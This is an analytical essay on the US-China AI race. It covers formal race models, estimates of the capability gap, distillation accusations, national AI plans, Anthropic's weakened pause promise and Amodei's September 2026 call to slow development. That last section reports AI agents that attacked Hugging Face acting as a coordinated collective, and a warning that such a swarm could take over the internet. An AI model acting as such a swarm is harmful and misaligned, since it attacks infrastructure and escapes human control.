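The first game and *Racing to the Precipice* are about different kinds of uncertainty. In the first game, the United States does not know whether China will race, and learning that China has decided not to removes the main American reason for racing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, all the teams know they are racing, and the uncertainty is about ability. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a good reason to take more risks.

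The two models also differ in what players can choose. Governments in the first game choose their speed and can both stop, while teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only how careful to be, and one team always wins. The paper mentions that teams could agree to move away from the race, but its calculations leave this out.

An inspection that confirmed a pause can therefore calm a rival that would prefer to hold back, because it shows intent. A leaked test score shows capability, and could frighten a rival that had believed it was comfortably ahead. One document may reveal both, so the same disclosure could reassure Beijing about American plans and alarm it about American progress.

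### When small leads decide the race

The more capable team wins every time in *Racing to the Precipice* if both take equal care. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They keep the same basic choices but add a parameter, m, for how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of victory. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of winning is

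e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not enmity. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 73% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader is certain to win and the model becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small reduction in caution greatly improves the chance of winning. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart and cut corners on safety if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that, unless the race is highly decisive, states are safer when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. In the case they plot, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private information becomes safer than public information at a decisiveness of about m = 6. States that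 do not know even their own capability are always at least as safe as states that know only their own.

They illustrate both effects with Cold War history, using American overestimates of Soviet missiles to show the danger of secrecy and the launch of Sputnik to show the danger of openness. Because they chose these cases to illustrate the theory, the fit is only weak evidence for it.

Two extensions bear on the rivalry over AI. In the first, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, which makes the race more dangerous because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This seems closer to AI, where the second-placed country would keep running its models. In the second, a government that cares less about disasters also makes its rival less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies might be such governments, but they cite research on how democracies treat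 casualties in war, which is thin support for a claim about how Beijing handles AI.

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume it is higher when states expect rapid and certain progress. In 2023 they warned against believing hype about language models while experts still thought human-level AI was decades away. By the same reasoning, a government that now expects it within a few years would behave as if the race were more decisive. Public information may then do harm even though it would have helped earlier.

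In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise related work as finding that a larger gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A bitter rival that is far behind may gamble because it would lose anyway if it worked carefully. An American lead would therefore make the race safer only if Beijing regarded losing as tolerable.

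All of these results assume that what each side knows is fixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real states can spy, boast about their capabilities or hide them, and leave that for later research.

### New models in 2026

#### When the fear of disaster is large enough

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a loss of control would have to seem to states before they preferred a moratorium on superintelligence. In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, while pausing carries none. The harm from a catastrophe, C, is measured relative to the value of a safe win, which is set at 1.

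The formulas give two thresholds for C when the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and small leads matter a great deal. If C is below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if the other pauses and races if the other races, as in the first game. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. When luck plays a larger part, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. If the states are unequal, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

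Roussel and colleagues describe their uncertainty parameter as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their equations somebody always wins, and the parameter only weakens the link between capability and victory, as a lower m does in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. The states also know how far apart they are. Roussel and colleagues only conjecture that uncertainty about this gap would make a moratorium easier, in line with *Racing to the Precipice*.

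They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, and cite open letters, polls and the safety institutes founded since 2023. Some of this evidence is out of date, because Trump has revoked the Biden executive order they mention. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. Readers can check the formulas regardless of who paid for them, but the claim about growing fear of losing control needs better evidence.

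*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion from a model in which states decide when to deploy AGI. Racing can be rational even though both sides would suffer in a disaster, because the winner takes almost all of the prize. Each side counts only its own losses and so deploys too early. Sharing enough of the winner's gains would remove the incentive to race. Verification slows the race during development but makes the last stage, when one side may be about to break out, unstable. The conclusion differs from that of Roussel and colleagues largely because of how big the prize is compared with the disaster, which nobody can observe in advance.

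Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have studied cases between these positions. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, includes the returns that states earn during the race and their beliefs about costs and timing. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

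#### Seeing a rival stop

Most of the models so far allow each side one choice. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that watch each other as they develop a technology. Each firm advances at a constant speed until it stops for good. More advanced technology brings more profit, but continuing to develop it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, think their results may also apply to countries.

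If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. Competition still takes them further than one firm would go alone. In one numerical example, firms whose shares of the profits do not depend on who is ahead stop after about 1 unit of time, when the rate of disaster has reached 0.3 per unit. With stronger rivalry, they may continue for about 3.5 units, until the rate reaches 0.8.

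If news that one firm has stopped reaches the other slowly enough, both may race forever, and disaster is then certain. The firm that stopped first would fall behind while its rival continued, and would be no safer in the meantime. This result is the clearest formal support for the claim that uncertainty about a rival makes a race worse, although the firms are uncertain about whether the rival has stopped, not about how capable it is.

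Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that the rival is irrational and will never stop. When trust is low, the firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race forever. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. More transparency can do harm in the middle range, because a firm that expects to see quickly when its rival stops may prefer to wait and stop second. Even faster detection removes that problem.

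In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the same two economists model firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. Both firms race when the danger is low. If it is high, they pace themselves, with the leader waiting for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can sustain itself, and which one occurs depends on the firms' expectations. Faster safety research makes pacing easier but does not rule out a race.

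In another version of the model, firms can hide a new capability until they deploy it. The longer a firm can hide it, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, which makes breaking away more tempting and pacing harder to sustain. Knowledge of a rival's capability therefore supports restraint here, unlike in *Racing to the Precipice*, because a firm that sees a new capability still has time to react. For the United States and China, the most important information in this model would be about systems that laboratories have built but not released.

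## What each side can learn about the other's progress

Washington can examine China's best AI models more closely than Beijing can examine America's. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, as the American research institute Epoch AI notes, so anyone can download them. The leading American models run on servers that their developers control, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. Neither government can easily see what the other country's laboratories have built but not released.

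### Sources of knowledge

A published model shows what its developers could do when they finished training it, usually weeks or months earlier. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the Chinese company's model and ran it on CAISI's own servers. Developers' papers add details about methods, chips and sometimes costs, but they choose what to leave out.

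Benchmark scores appear within days of a release, but they are easy to misread because developers can tune their models to public tests and the easier tests no longer separate good models from very good ones. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of high-school mathematics problems, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. But on PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. The forum post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Tests can also underrate Chinese models, because testers who reach them through outside hosting services may get a degraded version.

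Company statements come first and are the least reliable. DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model level with American models that were two months old, but CAISI (2026) judged it about eight months behind. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 30 of 35 benchmarks on which Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8, using Moonshot's figures from the model's announcement in July 2026. American companies also have reasons to be selective, because a rival close behind is an argument for chip controls and a long lead reassures investors.

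Stating the gap as a percentage can also make it look misleadingly small. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored about 5% below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in the spring of 2026, but the index has no natural zero, so that percentage depends on where the scale starts. The difference was almost 8 points. Epoch AI finds that the best score rises by only 14 points a year, so this difference represents more than six months of progress.

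Chips and data centres give an idea of what a country could build later. Satellite images can show a large building and its power supply long before it opens, but not what the chips inside are computing. Planning documents can show which chips a project intends to use. Reuters examined over 150 Chinese government documents, contracts and investment plans and found projects worth more than $3.2 billion that call for restricted Nvidia chips, according to the investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *The Nvidia Scandal Could Help America Win the AI Race*. That sum covers whole facilities, some of them not yet built, and a plan that names a chip does not prove that anyone obtained it. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Any such ratio is rough because smuggled chips and chips rented abroad are hard to count.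 Bessent guessed in November that China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips, Reuters reported.

Researchers who change employers or move home take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed, but their knowledge of a former employer's plans goes out of date within months. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China and that a growing number stay there. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, which makes this kind of knowledge harder to get.

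Spies could in principle learn about unreleased models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. He had copied files about Google's chips and data-centre software in 2022 and 2023. Those files would help someone build a supercomputer, but they would not show how good Google's next model was. Outsiders cannot judge how much either government has learned from spying.

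Information held by one part of a government may also not reach the rest of it, or the public. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results went unused for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. In August 2026, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) complained to the department that CAISI had stopped publishing some of its findings on Chinese models.

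### Estimates of the gap

Most estimates express the gap as a time lag, meaning how long ago the leading models were as good as the followers are now. The main estimates come from CAISI, Epoch AI (in *Open-weight models*) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026.

| Date | Source | Comparison | Lag |
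|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, overall | 7 months on average since 2023, range 4 to 14 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, overall | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, overall | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models | 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
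| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's index combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient towards open models, because one counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of statistical resamples. If it had to have the higher actual score, the lag would be six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The apparent size of the gap therefore depends on how it is measured.

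CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving it is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fits this formula to all the results together to give each model a single ability score. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, on a scale where every 200 additional points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were therefore more than ten times DeepSeek's. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it is harder to suspect it of picking tests to embarrass DeepSeek. However, its parent agency, NIST, describes CAISI as a key part of efforts to secure American leadership in AI, so agreement from a foreign institute is useful.

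On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. CAISI also found the two models comparable on cyber. In AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulation result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. In tests of models released in the first nine months of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

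AISI also warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes' joint test, gives an early indication. K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser's software, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so on 20. The cyber gap may therefore have widened since the spring. Epoch AI's October figure would fit that, though it comes from different tests.

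None of the open-weight figures measures the gap between the two countries. Epoch AI's open-weight group includes American models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and leaves out Chinese models available only through the developer's servers, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. The open-weight lag would almost vanish without any progress in China if Meta published the weights of a model as good as GPT-5.5. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the lag could grow even while China kept pace.

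The scores that Epoch AI published with its May estimate allow a rough comparison of the two countries. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (August 2025) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), so it was about five months behind US models at release. Together with CAISI's results, this suggests that China's best released models were roughly five to eight months behind in the first half of 2026.

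### Models held back from release

All these estimates compare released models, but the race is between laboratories. The lag between laboratories equals the lag between released models, plus the time American companies hold back a finished model, minus the time Chinese companies hold one back. For example, if the lag between released models is six months, and American companies wait four months and Chinese companies wait one, the lag between laboratories is nine months. These waiting times are hypothetical, because companies rarely reveal the real ones.

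In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it to everyone. On a test of writing software exploits, CAISI measured 57% for Mythos Preview, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. A Chinese analyst who could test only public American models would have underestimated what American companies could do. Anthropic had at least announced the model. If a model were unannounced, Chinese officials would have to guess what American companies had, and cautious officials might overestimate it.

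Holding models back can also mislead Americans about China's progress. If US companies start testing their models longer before release, the gap between the two countries' public models will shrink and China will appear to be catching up, even if nothing has changed inside the laboratories. Americans also can't rule out that a Chinese company or military institute is hiding a strong model, though China's shortage of chips makes a large secret lead unlikely.

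### The DeepSeek surprise

Before 2025 many Americans thought the US had a long lead over China in AI. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, put it at two or three years. On Epoch AI's index, the first Chinese model to surpass GPT-4 appeared that month, 14 months after GPT-4.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, then little known abroad, released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. OpenAI had introduced its first such model only four months earlier. DeepSeek said training had cost about $6 million. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment.

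Little of this had been secret. DeepSeek had released a preview of R1 in November 2024 and the model it was built on, V3, in December. In V3's technical report, DeepSeek gave the cost of the final training run and said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The wider shock came largely because people had not paid attention to these releases, though even those who had read the report misjudged how quickly others would copy OpenAI's method.

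Several conclusions that people drew from R1 turned out to be wrong:

- China had caught up. The forum post *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that R1 did not fully match the new American reasoning models. OpenAI's o3, released that April, scored 7 points higher than R1 on Epoch AI's index, and no Chinese model had passed o3 by the end of the year.
- A frontier model cost $6 million. This left out salaries, research, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips.
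- Advanced chips no longer mattered much. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the American chip ban was his problem, not money. In July 2026 Moonshot reportedly stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked computing power.
- Businesses would switch to R1. According to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but they contrast it with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which they consider capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

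One conclusion that held up was that a Chinese company with fewer chips could reproduce a new American method within months. Others have since done the same. In November 2025 CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release and saw growing depth in China's AI sector. DeepSeek and Z.ai later overtook it, so American analysts now have to watch several companies.

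In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that many Americans are still reacting to the shock of DeepSeek. Tests have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet people suspect a hidden advantage that the tests miss. Qian thinks they mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. If so, publishing better measurements of the gap would reassure US officials less than one might hope.

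### Distillation

It is harder to measure how well China could do without American models to learn from. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely distill their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Its evidence was internet addresses, patterns in the requests and information from other companies. The White House's accusation of "industrial-scale" campaigns followed that spring.

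Anthropic's accusation is credible, since the method is cheap and the temptation obvious. But Anthropic did not publish its logs, so outsiders cannot check who controlled the accounts. It also competes with the companies it accused and campaigns for strict chip controls. How much the answers improved the Chinese models is unknown, and even complete logs would not show it.

DeepSeek has denied the original charge. It told reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model would have included text written by AI. The denial does not cover the other companies or DeepSeek's later models.

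Distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is much weaker at hacking than its general scores would suggest, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. American models refuse many requests for help with hacking, which may have left less to copy. But Kimi K3 could also be weaker because its developer spent less effort on hacking.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow closely. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Chinese laboratories do it through distillation, by reusing efficiency gains that Americans have already proven, by training on the same specialised data, and by reading about promising techniques.

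China is six or seven months behind the United States, and would be an estimated 13 or 14 months behind without American models to learn from. If that estimate is right, an American slowdown would not necessarily give China the lead. By holding back new models for an extra six months, US companies would also leave Chinese companies with fewer new models to learn from, and the gap might barely change. But if Chinese laboratories owe most of their progress to their own work, they would gain on the Americans during that time. The higher figure is much less certain than the lower one because nobody has observed Chinese AI without American models to follow.

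Restrictions on copying may provide some evidence of how much Chinese progress depends on it. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in November that chip controls and a crackdown on copying through distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If the lag grows during the crackdown, copying was probably important, though tighter chip controls could also widen it.

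### Is China racing to AGI?

A country whose AI is months behind may be racing to build AGI, or may mainly want to use the AI that already exists. Analysts cannot tell which from benchmarks, so they look at plans, spending and speeches.

China's main recent plan, the "AI Plus" initiative that the State Council issued in August 2025, is about using AI. It aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and it sets no date for AGI. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. That July he asked whether every province really needed to invest in AI, computing power and electric cars, which suggests he does not want to put every available resource into a single race.

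Public spending also suggests that China's government is not racing to reach AGI first. A national AI investment fund set up in early 2025 has about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion, while Alibaba alone promised 380 billion yuan for cloud computing and AI over three years. Beijing has also discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips and lets companies give their best models away. A government trying to reach AGI first would probably do neither. However, both policies would also suit a government that expects a long race, wants its own chips before it speeds up, and hopes that free models will win users abroad.

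Some evidence supports the other reading. China's 2017 plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase often translated as AGI. It can also mean general-purpose AI, including ordinary chatbots, so the translation may make the policy sound more ambitious than it was.

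Chinese companies are clearer about their aims. Liang has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would only be a step towards superintelligence. These aims are not state policy, but the state could adopt them quickly because it has great influence over the companies. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours, so some might welcome the state's help.

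On balance, the Chinese government seems to want wide use of AI first, and to support companies that pursue AGI without organising a race to build it. A decision to concentrate scarce chips in one laboratory, or a sudden end to open-weight releases, would be a reason to revise that view. A secret programme is possible, but it would need computing power that China's companies already lack.

### How Chinese analysts read American aims

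The American government has been more explicit. Its AI plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race* and quotes Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

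Even proposals to slow AI development include this aim. In a September 2026 essay that Qian quotes, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for slowing development and for keeping the democracies' lead as large as possible so that they could slow down without falling behind. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. An analyst in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the United States would keep trying to increase its lead, however large it became.

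Cai Cuihong of Fudan University thinks the competition over AI is a security dilemma that only shared guardrails would ease. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thinks the very idea of an AI race weakens incentives for safety and increases mistrust. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, proposed a "race to the top" on safety instead. Concordia AI, which collected these views in May 2026, notes that the scholars do not speak for the government. They also favour dialogue and write partly for foreigners, so what Xi hears from his security services may be harsher.

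Chinese readers can also overestimate how united Washington is. The commission's advice did not become policy, Trump's cabinet argued publicly about chips, and the companies building AGI have their own commercial plans. Americans make a similar mistake when they treat Wu's talk of superintelligence as a statement of what Xi wants.

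## How the rivalry has shaped decisions at home

Leaders in both countries cite the rivalry when they spend money on AI or refuse to regulate it. They would want some of the same policies even without a rival, because AI also promises growth, profit and prestige. A speech about the race is therefore weak evidence that fear of the other country sped up development or weakened safeguards. The evidence is stronger if the fear came before the decision, and if the people who express it still act on it when doing so hurts their other interests.

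### Washington's plan to win

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Its stated purpose was "global AI dominance", according to *White House unveils US AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. According to *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, the plan directs agencies to remove rules that might slow AI development and to speed up permits for data centres, but its goals are not binding.

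*White House unveils sweeping plan to "win" global AI race through deregulation* (Edwards, 2025) reports that critics explained the plan more simply, as a favour to the big technology companies. The administration had consulted the industry while drafting it. McDermott Will & Emery note that much of the plan repeats what Trump already wanted, including deregulation, more American manufacturing and restrictions on the content AI produces. The content restrictions have little to do with China.

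The timing supports the critics, because deregulation was already Trump's policy when the DeepSeek shock gave him a better argument for it. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1 and a week before American markets reacted. On 23 January he ordered his staff to write the plan.

The rivalry may even have saved some safeguards. An administration so hostile to regulation might otherwise have closed CAISI, the government's testing centre, but the plan called for it to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and to study Chinese models.

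### China as an argument against regulation

Companies have cited competition with China to argue for rules that would benefit them anyway. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws and to protect their right to train on copyrighted work. It warned that if Chinese developers could use such work and Americans could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". OpenAI was also facing copyright lawsuits from newspapers and authors, so it would have wanted that protection regardless of China.

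The argument that state AI laws would help China has had mixed success. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws. Supporters of the ban said a patchwork of state rules would help China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court instead. Fear of China evidently influenced the White House more than the Senate, where many Republicans wanted their states to be able to protect children and musicians.

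The American executives Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei also draw opposite conclusions about chip sales from the rivalry with China. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary on Amodei's latest proposals, Amodei backs three bills to tighten chip controls but wants any federal safety law to let states go further. He had publicly opposed the attempt to block state laws. Tighter chip controls suit his company, although allowing stricter state laws would expose it to more regulation.

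The lack of a federal law on frontier AI is weak evidence that the China argument has swayed Congress, because Congress often fails to regulate technology. It has not passed a comprehensive privacy law either, despite many years of trying.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead over competitors.

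Anthropic reasoned that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued. This is the logic of the race games, and it led the company to weaken a safeguard, at least on paper. The alternative explanation is commercial. Anthropic would have lost customers and revenue if it had paused, and it was to go public nine months later.

The competitors that matter most for this condition are American. Amodei wrote in November that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If those figures are right, OpenAI or Google would deprive Anthropic of a significant lead long before a Chinese company did. The change is therefore good evidence that competition weakened a promise, though it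 does little to show that China was the cause.

### "AI Plus" and Chinese chips

The stated purpose of China's "AI Plus" plan is to raise productivity, and the country's slow growth and ageing workforce are reason enough for such a plan. It came out a month after Washington's plan, but Premier Li Qiang had already announced an "AI Plus" initiative in March 2024, and the name recalls the "Internet Plus" campaign of 2015. The rivalry may have added urgency, but the plan's targets concern adoption. A government reacting mainly to American laboratories would probably also have set targets for the models themselves.

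China's spending on domestic chips is much stronger evidence of the effect of rivalry. Its national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, in 2014, and 204 billion in its second, in 2019. The third round, in May 2024, came after the American chip controls of 2022 and 2023 and raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), as much as the first two together.

Beijing had wanted its own chip industry long before that, as the first round shows, and Chinese chipmakers and local officials welcome subsidies whatever the reason. But Beijing has also acted on the fear of dependence, restricting purchases of Nvidia's H200 even while Chinese developers were short of computing power. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), says each country wants to prevent the other from gaining "a tech chokepoint".

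China's decision to make its own chips is the clearest example in either country of the rivalry speeding up development, but uncertainty about American progress had little to do with it. Washington published its chip rules and Chinese companies felt the effects, which gave Beijing enough reason to act. Better information about American models, such as OpenAI's, would hardly have changed that decision.

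### Rules that slow Chinese companies

China's government has made its companies wait for permission to launch chatbots, so winning the race is not its only concern. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion in China must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. The service must respect "core socialist values". Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after receiving approval. ChatGPT had been available to Americans since November 2022.

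China's rules on generative AI show some sensitivity to competition. The draft of April 2023 would have made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data. The final version requires them to take effective measures to improve the data's truth and accuracy, and exempts research that does not reach the public. Companies and Chinese legal scholars had complained that the draft was unworkable, and the economy was weak, so fear of falling behind the United States was at most one reason for the change.

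The exemption also makes the rules weaker evidence about a race. Most of the obligations begin when a laboratory offers a model to others, so it can train a very capable one before they apply. According to the Bulgarian news site Vesti, China's leaders treat security regulation at home and competition abroad as separate matters and are unwilling to accept outside limits on development. Vesti also reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has warned that misuse of AI could endanger political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure. Beijing has accepted some commercial delay to control information, but it has not yet shown that it would accept a similar delay to prevent a loss of control over AI.

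### The September call, and two refusals

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for companies to improve AI more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a devoted collective, and a more capable collective could cause catastrophic damage. He thought such a swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

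Amodei argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models are worth studying, and "an extra year or two" before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee, which Anthropic promised to allow at once.
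- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law stands in the way.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026) names Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among those who rejected the idea.

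The simple account of the race needs some amendment if its leaders are calling for it to slow down. One cynical explanation, which Alberto mentions, is that the essay was marketing before a share sale. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for one and that Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion for infrastructure and AI development. Warnings about a product's power can advertise it, and the leading companies would benefit from rules that preserved the current ranking. But Anthropic later delayed its next product, which marketing would not have required.

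Amodei's proposal also left the rivalry with China in place. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted strict controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would involve, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

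#### Trump

Trump dismissed the call the next day. He said the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", the Los Angeles Times reports. The quoted remark is about how much is at stake, and he would presumably have made it whichever country was second. Alberto recounts that Altman replied indirectly, appealing to prestige by pointing out that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

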